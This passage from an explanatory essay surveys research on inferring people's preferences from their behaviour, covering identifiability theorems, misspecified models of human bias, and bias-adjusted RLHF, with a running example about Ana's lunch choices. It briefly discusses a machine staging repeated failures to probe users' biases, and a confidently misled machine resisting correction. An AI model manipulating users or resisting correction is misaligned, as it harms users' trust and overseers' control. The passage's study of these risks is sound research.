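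Christiano thinks designers can solve this problem in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts this will work for designing a city or running a company. The usual method in machine learning is to prefer the model that predicts better, but that doesn't help here because the table already predicts everything, and a perfect predictor gives you only a perfect mimic. He also suspects that a complete science of the mind might show that the question has no well-defined answer. He thinks any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what Ana would mean by her goals.

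*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) formalises this worry as a theorem. A planner $p$ is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. A planner and a reward function $R$ are compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

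To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for every reward function $R$, so even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, and nobody would seriously propose this planner for Ana's whole life. But more believable planners also leave room for conflicting accounts of what she wants:

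| Reading of Ana | Reward of a doughnut, compared with a salad | Planner | What a maximiser buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes doughnuts | +0.85 | Boltzmann with $\beta = 1$ | A doughnut every day |
| She likes salad but yields to nearby temptation | −1 | The same, except that a treat in plain view seems 1.85 better than it is | A salad every day |
| She has only habits | 0 | Buys doughnuts on 70% of days, whatever the rewards | Either, since nothing makes one better |
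| She seeks what she dislikes | −0.85 | Boltzmann with $\beta = -1$ | A salad every day |

All four readings predict doughnuts on 70% of days, so an imitator never has to choose among them. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that identifying the correct reading is crucial for a designer who wants to know the person's real preferences.

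Watching Ana in other places would not settle this. Suppose that on a route with no doughnut shop in view, she goes for salad on 73% of days. The temptation reading predicts this rate, and the doughnut-liking reading in the table doesn't. But a defender of the doughnut-liking reading can reply that Ana likes doughnuts when they are nearby and not when they require a detour. This gives doughnuts a different reward on each route and fits her behaviour on both. The theorem applies to her complete policy, including every route she could take, so no further observation would rule out the revised reading.

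### How much a machine could lose

The regret of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ is the best achievable value minus the value that $\pi$ achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that see a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy $\pi$ a machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

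$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

The reason is that every reward function has a negative. Let $M$ be the worst possible regret, and take a reward function $R$ under which the best and worst policies differ in value by $M$. The value of the machine's policy under $R$ lies between theirs. Its gap from the best policy is its regret under $R$. The best and worst policies swap under $-R$, so its gap from the worst policy under $R$ is its regret under $-R$. The two regrets add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more.

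Suppose one of the two lunches is worth 1 to Ana and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it always buys doughnuts, it loses either nothing or 2 units a day compared with buying the lunch she wants. If it tosses a coin, it loses an average of 1 unit a day in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a similar result for archives of a person's life. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive with the same probability, but the person would prefer different actions in them, any method that relies only on the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A longer archive of the same kind won't help. The paper doesn't rule out machines learning what someone prefers, since reliable statements from the person, experiments, or well-founded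 limits on which worlds are possible could each tell the two worlds apart.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often face this kind of problem, because many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work for inferring what someone wants. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

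Any such program becomes a program for the person's policy with one short addition, an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because a programmer who already has the policy can build each of them in a few lines:

- an indifferent planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything
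- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

A machine that maximised the reward from the indifferent pair would have nothing to aim for. With the greedy pair's reward it would copy the person, and with the anti-greedy pair's reward it would do anything except what the person does. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out these pairs. A designer could ban all three, but others would remain, such as a pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

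Favouring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a reasonable account of what someone wants from its opposite. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit the behaviour, so does the reward function $-R$ with a planner that reverses the sign of its input before using $p$. The two pairs are about equally simple, because a program that looks for the lowest number is about as long as one that looks for the highest.

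"About as long" means as long, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language. A 2018 NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft objected that the results don't mean much if this constant is large. In the final version, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which it is small.

They also conjecture that the reasonable account is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable account has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete table of behaviour would include the size of the effect, but not the judgement that being swayed by the digits is a mistake while paying more for better chocolate is not.

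The conjecture could be false. If people's behaviour comes from something like a planner pursuing wants, the reasonable account might be the shortest program for the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because a programmer would have to build them from the reasonable account. That would weaken the case against using simplicity to choose between accounts, but the reversed account of the person's wants would still be about as simple as the right one.

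Two accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour, yet a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other. This difference answers a more general objection, that physics has the same problem and still produces usable theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute it without refuting general relativity as well, but an engineer could use either theory because their predictions are identical.

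In the comments on that essay, one reader describes someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One explanation is that the person doesn't really want coffee and is making a mistake by drinking it. Another is that the person is making a mistake by avoiding heroin, because they would enjoy it and then seek more. Both explanations can fit everything the person does, but a machine acting on the second would supply heroin.

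### Biased people who look unbiased

Rival explanations of a person's behaviour can differ in what they assume about the world, as well as about what the person wants. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Before each choice, the user draws a guess at each option's success rate from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess, a common method called Thompson sampling. A machine sees the choices but not their results.

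Some users have a fixed bias in how they perceive results. They register a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ therefore seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose Ana chooses between two cafés, one of which serves a good lunch 50% of the time and the other 70%. If she registers a good lunch as good with probability $u = 0.8$ and a bad one as good with probability $v = 0.1$, she registers good lunches as often as an unbiased person would at cafés with rates of 45% and 59%. Ana and that unbiased person start with the same beliefs, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. They are then equally likely to register a good lunch, so they update their beliefs in the same way, and the same is true of every later choice. The machine can therefore never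 tell them apart. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, even the best possible classifier was right only half the time.

In this example the bias is fairly harmless, because Ana still ranks the cafés correctly. Rewriting the formula as $\nu = v + (u-v)\mu$ shows that her ranking is correct whenever $u$ is greater than $v$ and reversed whenever $u$ is less than $v$. With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, the 50% café seems to be good 55% of the time and the 70% café only 45%. A machine that watched Ana settle on the worse café would see the same behaviour as if that café were better. It could tell the two cases apart by checking how good the lunches were, since the proof assumes that the machine doesn't see results.

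Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which users overlook an option's failures more often the more confident they are in it. Such a user can keep choosing a bad option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices.

A machine can detect confirmation bias by making the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, but a user with strong confirmation bias barely notices the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two kinds of user behaved almost completely differently (a total variation distance of 0.9) after 16 rounds if the machine could force users to keep choosing the option, and after 27 if it could only make their free choices fail. The theoretical guarantee for the forced version was 260 rounds.

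However, the simulated bias was extreme. The formula and settings that Biechy and colleagues report imply that the biased user noticed only about one failure in 3,600 at the start of the test. Much weaker biases were still detectable, but the weakest were not.

The test also doesn't work for every bias. If a user with a fixed bias never mistakes a failure for a success ($v = 0$), that user sees forced failures the same way an unbiased user does, so the machine learns nothing from them. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify a fixed bias with $v$ above 0, and whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. They have not tried the method on people. They accept that 16 forced failures in a row would badly frustrate users, lose their trust or make them give up, and they say that real systems should never fabricate results. As a safer alternative, they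 suggest showing consenting users true evidence against their beliefs when little is at stake.

### Weak preferences and unfinished learning

Developers often learn what people want by asking them to compare two chatbot answers. The standard model, Boltzmann rationality applied to two options, treats an even split in people's choices as a sign that the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can be "hard because close" or "hard because hidden". In the second case, one answer may contain a dangerous error that few readers notice.

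Xing's model lets beta, which here measures attention, vary from one comparison to the next, and adds a default tendency $\eta$ towards one of the answers:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \eta + \beta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

If 52% of readers choose answer $A$, the log-odds of choosing $A$ are 0.08. This fits two nearly equal answers, with a reward gap of 0.08 and $\beta = 1$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly readers respond to the gap. It also fits an $A$ that is better by 8 units, if readers hardly notice the difference and $\beta = 0.01$. And it fits a $B$ that is better by 8 units, if $\beta = 0.01$ and $A$'s confident tone gives it a default advantage of 0.16. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults will explain the data exactly, so more comparisons can't distinguish these three explanations.

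If there were no defaults, the majority would always favour the better answer, although its size still wouldn't show how much better that answer was. But it is hard to justify assuming this about readers who like a confident tone.

Data can sometimes show that the standard model is wrong. If attention is constant and there are no defaults, the log odds of $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$ must add up to zero. Xing found that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, break this rule by more than chance would explain. This is evidence against the standard model, but it doesn't show which answers are better. Xing suggests also recording how long people take and where they look, which can provide information that their choices don't.

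People who are still finding out what they like present a milder problem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A machine can then do nearly as well as the viewer by predicting that the viewer's last choice is best. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes anything else. The viewer might like comedies almost as much as thrillers or find them unbearable, so the machine might not know whether to suggest one when no thrillers are available.

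If the viewer instead makes Boltzmann choices and their estimates converge on their true tastes, the machine can learn the rewards of all the options from how often the viewer picks each one. It still has to fix the total of the rewards, because adding the same constant to every reward wouldn't change the viewer's choices. For example, a viewer who keeps watching an occasional comedy reveals how much they like comedies. This result depends on knowing beta and on the viewer's mistakes fading as they learn. The biases that Biechy and colleagues study don't fade, because the user learns from distorted experience.

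### Assumptions people share about one another

People constantly judge what others want, and often agree. If Ana sighs as she buys her doughnut and says she meant to have a salad, most of her friends will think she probably gave in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as machines, so her friends must be using assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They hope a small set of these assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

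*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a machine might work out what people prefer. Programmers label a few examples, such as a case of a known bias, and add a few general rules, for instance that people are at least weakly rational. These give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then use the labelled examples to interpret everything people have written about preferences, including psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias.

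In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having a taste for something, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A machine might then sort the labelled cases correctly but make serious errors elsewhere. Reading more psychology wouldn't necessarily help, because a machine without the right starting point would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. The machine could explain Ana's remark about salad as something people say to seem disciplined.

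One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Ana, for example, buys doughnuts but approves of salad. If her wants are the same in both cases and only her biases differ, the mismatch is evidence of a bias. This seems a promising way to reduce the assumptions needed, but the machine still has to assume whether the purchase or the approval is closer to what she wants, and people's approval has its own biases.

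Looking inside the person's brain would raise a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his confident manner that his hand is even stronger. If Alice were a computer program, the code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and neurons have no such labels.

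Armstrong's optimistic scenario looks more realistic than it did in 2020, because language models can now discuss preferences and biases in much the way people do. A designer could train one to predict how people would distinguish what Ana wants from the mistakes she makes. The normative assumptions would then come from imitating human judges, so this form of reward inference would depend on how well the model imitated them in unfamiliar cases. It would work best where people agree, as they probably would about Ana's sigh.

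People don't always agree about which choices are rational. In 1974 the psychologists Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with a standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. In a case like that, the designer of a system that infers goals from behaviour has no shared assumption to build in and has to take a side.

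## What goes wrong when the assumed biases are wrong

If a designer is wrong about what counts as a mistake, the machine's rationality model will be wrong too, and the machine can infer that a person's bad habit is a goal. For example, Ana's purchases fit both a Boltzmann model in which she values doughnuts 0.85 units more than salads and a temptation model in which she prefers salad.

The usual formal model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ sets how strongly they discount. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes 100 dollars now over 110 dollars tomorrow, but would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the 100 dollars.

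Suppose Ana discounts this way, with $k = 1$ and delays in hours. Compared with a salad, a doughnut gives her 3 units of pleasure straight away and costs her 4.3 units an hour later, when she gets drowsy. At the shop door, the doughnut seems better by

$$3 - \frac{4.3}{2} = 0.85$$

so with $\beta = 1$ she buys it on 70% of days, exactly as in the record. At breakfast, four hours earlier, the same comparison gives $3/5 - 4.3/6 = -0.12$, so she plans to have salad. Without any discounting, the doughnut is 1.3 units worse than the salad. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as what a person really prefers, which is itself an assumption, though one that Ana at breakfast would probably share.

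A maximiser buys only doughnuts under the Boltzmann model and only salads under the temptation model. The table compares how much each machine loses per day, on average, compared with always buying the better lunch:

| What is true of Ana | Imitator | Maximiser with the Boltzmann model | Maximiser with the temptation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad is better by 1.3, but doughnuts tempt her | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0 |
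| Doughnuts are better by 0.85 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.85 |

The imitator shows Ana's bias as often as she does, so it is never the best or the worst of the three. A maximiser with the wrong model acts without any of the resistance she had. It may also pursue the mistaken goal where she has no such habit, for instance by ordering doughnuts to her home in the evening.

Evans and colleagues built a system that considers both kinds of explanation. It starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, discount rates and levels of random error, and finds the combinations that best explain a person's choices. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as random error. The system that allowed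 for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Both the people's answers and the system's estimate were close to even, which seems right given only three trips. The richer model helps here mainly by avoiding a confident mistake.

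### Ways to misread a person

A designer can be wrong about how far ahead someone plans. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a traveller on a small grid who looks at most four steps ahead, and so goes to a nearby reward without noticing one further away. A designer who uses a Boltzmann model, which assumes the traveller considered both, would conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. An imitator would also go to the nearby reward, but a system that maximises the inferred rewards might still choose it on a new map where both are equally close and the traveller would take the larger one.

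Inconsistent discounting can make someone look indifferent to things they care about. Steinhardt and Evans's 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper and does it on the last one. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a model that assumes rational choice with random errors assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she finally does it, the model treats her behaviour as mostly random, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

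An imitator of Alice would also put off the paper but would write it on the ninth day. A maximiser acting on the first model's estimate after six days would never write it.

The machine can also be wrong about what the person knows. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A machine that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. The person may also know more than the machine assumes. If the machine has no access to the police warning behind one of Omar's refusals, it may infer that he dislikes lending to people like the customer he turned down. An imitator without access to the warning can't reproduce his decision properly either, but it doesn't acquire the aim of turning such people away.

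Long-term plans make these errors harder to detect. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict less accurately if it gets a few details wrong, so choosing the model with the best predictions could select the wrong goal. An imitator needs only the predictions. If it gets the last day wrong, it fails at the task, but a system that maximises the inferred goal might keep finding new boring tasks for the person to do.

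People also overlook options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. An imitator would buy the same peanuts, but a robot that maximises the inferred preferences might look for flashy and expensive versions of everything else on the list.

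Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids where a person wants to reach a goal quickly and avoid lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The typical loss was zero, because most errors didn't change the robot's best route, but the average varied greatly with the kind of error. When the robot assumed the person had all their real options plus a better one they didn't have, the average loss was 0.23. When the robot also left out some of the real options, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst loss was 24.7.

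In the worst cases, the person chose the worst route on the robot's list. It was the least bad of several poor routes open to the person, but the robot thought better ones were available and concluded that the person liked lava and long journeys. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, which makes this mistake less likely. The robot in the peanut example has a list that is too long, so their advice reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

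### When the person is teaching

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may behave differently to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If both are allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either, while someone teaching the robot always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

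Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes ordinary behaviour, the probability falls to 1/3. If it assumes teaching, the probability falls to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching can therefore become certain of something false after seeing a single walk.

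Milli and Dragan prove that, when a person and a robot share a goal, a robot that wrongly expects the person to teach does no better, and may do worse, than a robot that wrongly assumes ordinary behaviour. A robot that assumes ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because a teacher by definition improves the result for that robot. With an ordinary person, it also does at least as well as any other robot would, including one that expects teaching.

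They then used recordings of 60 people crossing a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. The researchers had asked some of the participants to teach. Even from these participants, the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour inferred the penalties slightly more accurately, though the difference could have been due to chance. One reason was that 30% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the model of ordinary behaviour.

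Teaching also causes problems for imitation. People who were teaching often looped over safe tiles several times to show that the tiles were safe. An imitator would copy the loops, which are pointless when nobody is learning from them.

Choosing the rationality model that predicts people best doesn't always solve these problems, and Milli and Dragan show that it can make the inferred reward worse. In their example, people have one of two goals and take one of three actions. One model gives the recorded actions four times the probability that the other does. But when each model is used to infer goals from those actions, the better predictor gives the true goals a probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the worse predictor. The better predictor's advantage comes from an action that only one goal can produce, so both models identify the goal correctly in that case. Imitation doesn't have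 this problem, because predicting actions better always makes a better imitator.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the standard rationality models can tolerate with unlimited data. Let $g$ be the person's real planner and $f$ the planner the machine assumes. If the true reward function is $R$, the machine sees the policy $g(R)$ and settles on a reward function $\hat R$ that would explain it, so that

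$$f(\hat R) = g(R)$$

The assumed model tolerates the error if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters if the machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

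| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

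The optimality model is fragile because it assumes people never make mistakes. If Ana buys even one salad among her doughnuts, the model implies that salads and doughnuts are exactly equally good. The Boltzmann model can work even for people who don't follow its formula. For example, someone who buys the better lunch on 55% of days, whatever the stakes, doesn't follow the formula, but the machine still learns which lunch is better. The model fails when Ana is tempted because she then takes the worse action most often.

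A wrong $\beta$ rescales all the rewards without changing their order, so it matters only if the designer adds a term on another scale, as with the health penalty for doughnuts.

Errors about the discount factor or the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies if the discount factor $\gamma$ or the probabilities of each action's outcomes are wrong. The only exceptions are special cases, such as environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

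A small error in the discount factor $\gamma$ can matter when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a doughnut gives Ana 90.85 units of pleasure now and takes away 100 units in the next period, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its total value is $90.85 - 90 = 0.85$. A designer who knows the later loss but assumes $\gamma = 0.89$ will infer an immediate pleasure of 89.85, because $89.85 - 89$ is also 0.85. If the machine later plans with the correct $\gamma$, it calculates the doughnut's value as $89.85 - 90 = -0.15$ and buys salad. A small error in the probability that the doughnut makes her drowsy could have the same effect.

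Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of such errors. It uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor $\gamma$ or in the environment model, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which they consider very large.

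They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a distance close to 1. For example, if Ana's share of doughnuts falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. Measured by this distance, that is the largest possible error, no matter how weak the preference is. Getting a truly weak preference backwards does Ana very little harm, but it could harm her a lot if her choices are nearly even only because she can't see an important difference, as with Xing's chatbot answers that contain a hidden error.

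These worst-case results show that some reward functions would be badly misread, but people's real reward functions may not be among them. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions the machine considers might avoid some problems, but the designer would then have to be sure that the true one was still included. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

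An imitator avoids this kind of error because it doesn't use a discount factor or infer a reward. If its probability of buying a doughnut each day is 0.2 percentage points too high, it buys about one extra doughnut every 500 days. Small errors can still add up over a long task, but they don't give the imitator a goal opposite to the person's.

### When a nearly right model is good enough

No model of human error will be perfect, so the safety of reward inference depends heavily on whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters, $\theta$, and measure the error in the human model by KL divergence.

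The pessimistic theorem applies whenever actions are continuous, like steering angles. For any set of recordings and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true parameters are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters.

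In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ sets whether they like low or high numbers. The machine takes a pick of 0.8 as evidence of a fairly high $\theta$. But suppose people with $\theta$ below 0.001, who mostly like low numbers, are also a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick numbers extremely close to 0.8. If this fixation covers an interval only a trillionth wide, they pick from it about once in a thousand times, so the model is nearly right about their picks overall. Yet a pick in that interval is overwhelming evidence that $\theta$ is low, and the machine infers that it is fairly high. Hong and colleagues point out that this requires a bias at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice.

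The optimistic theorem excludes such people. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least $c$, for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when the reward for chocolate goes up. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate and $\theta^*$ the truth, then

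$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\right]$$

where the average on the right is over the situations the person gets into. With $c = 1$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is about 0.2. Because the error is squared, guaranteeing half the error requires a quarter of the divergence.

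Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause, but these bounds are loose. If there are five possible actions, rewards go up to 1, and a person's discount factor is 0.95 while the model uses 0.99, their formula limits the divergence to 800, which is too high to be useful in practice. The bound does shrink to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the real one.

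Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a modified version of *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained an imitator on the combined recordings and treated it as the true human policy, then tried to infer the landing pad's location using models that ranged from a near-optimal player to the imitator itself. The estimates improved as the model got closer to the imitator, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

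The unknown reward in this test was a single number, though, so there were few ways to go wrong. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish when their curvature condition holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two reward functions. If $R$ is small enough, $R$ and $-R$ are very close by that measure, but a machine that maximised $R$ would do the opposite of one that maximised $-R$.

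Hong and colleagues accept that their condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, and warn that relying on the bound then could lead to catastrophically bad inference. Their results are a good reason to keep improving models of human error, but designers can't yet use them to determine whether a particular system's model is close enough.

### When biased behaviour is more informative

People's biases can also help reward inference if the machine models them correctly. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the inference. They created eight biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and the illusion of control, by changing parts of the standard calculation of value. They measured how much probability a machine with the correct model of the bias assigned to the true reward function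 after observing the simulated person.

In small random environments, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative about goals than perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. A biased person's behaviour may vary more with their goals than that of a rational person, who often does the same thing for a wide range of goals.

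In a driving simulation, for example, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the machine had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever the reward function was. Short-sighted drivers did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they overtook the car in front by going off the road. The probabilities below are typical values, calculated from the average logarithmic loss that Chan and colleagues report:

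| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Random guessing among the four would also be right 25% of the time, so the machine learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. Reward inference does have an advantage over imitation in this case. An imitator of the short-sighted driver would go off the road too, while a machine that understood the bias could learn that the driver likes speed and look for a safer way to provide it.

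The advantage depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues assumed that the biased people were Boltzmann rational, inference became much worse, and this drop was far larger than the differences between biases. In some cases the machine would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour. This can happen because a wrong model can make the machine confident in the wrong answer. With four equally likely reward functions, a machine that learns nothing gives the true one a 25% chance, while a machine that misreads the evidence might give it 1%. Such confidence could also make the machine less likely to accept correction from people.

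In many cases, a machine that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues also tested two models of short-sightedness, and assuming one when the simulated person followed the other still worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So a designer may not need to know exactly how short-sighted Ana is, but does need to realise that she is short-sighted. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and a real person has many at once.

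### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

To avoid assuming the wrong bias, a machine might try to learn a person's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, proposed doing this with demonstrations from many similar tasks. A person may want different things in each task but make the same kinds of mistake, so patterns that recur across tasks are evidence about how the person plans rather than about any one goal.

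Chan and colleagues report that learning the bias had only a very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation would. A wrong model of the bias and an inaccurate planner can cause similar errors, so trying to fix one problem may introduce the other.

According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Better networks alone are unlikely to fix this, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that separating the planner from the reward requires assumptions beyond the observed behaviour.

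### Adjusting for bias when training chatbots

Chatbot developers face a version of this problem when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The usual method assumes a single $\beta$ for all comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead set $\beta$ separately for each one. They ask a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then calculate

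$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tau - D)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice that is 20% likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one that is 80% likely gets 0.05.

They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases. A typical question of this kind describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. Horter and colleagues simulated the human choices by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons. The table shows how often the trained chatbots gave the right answer. Horter and colleagues didn't train an imitator, so its column shows what one would score if it matched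 the choices exactly:

| Share of choices that favour the right answer | Imitator | Fixed $\beta$ of 1 | Adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
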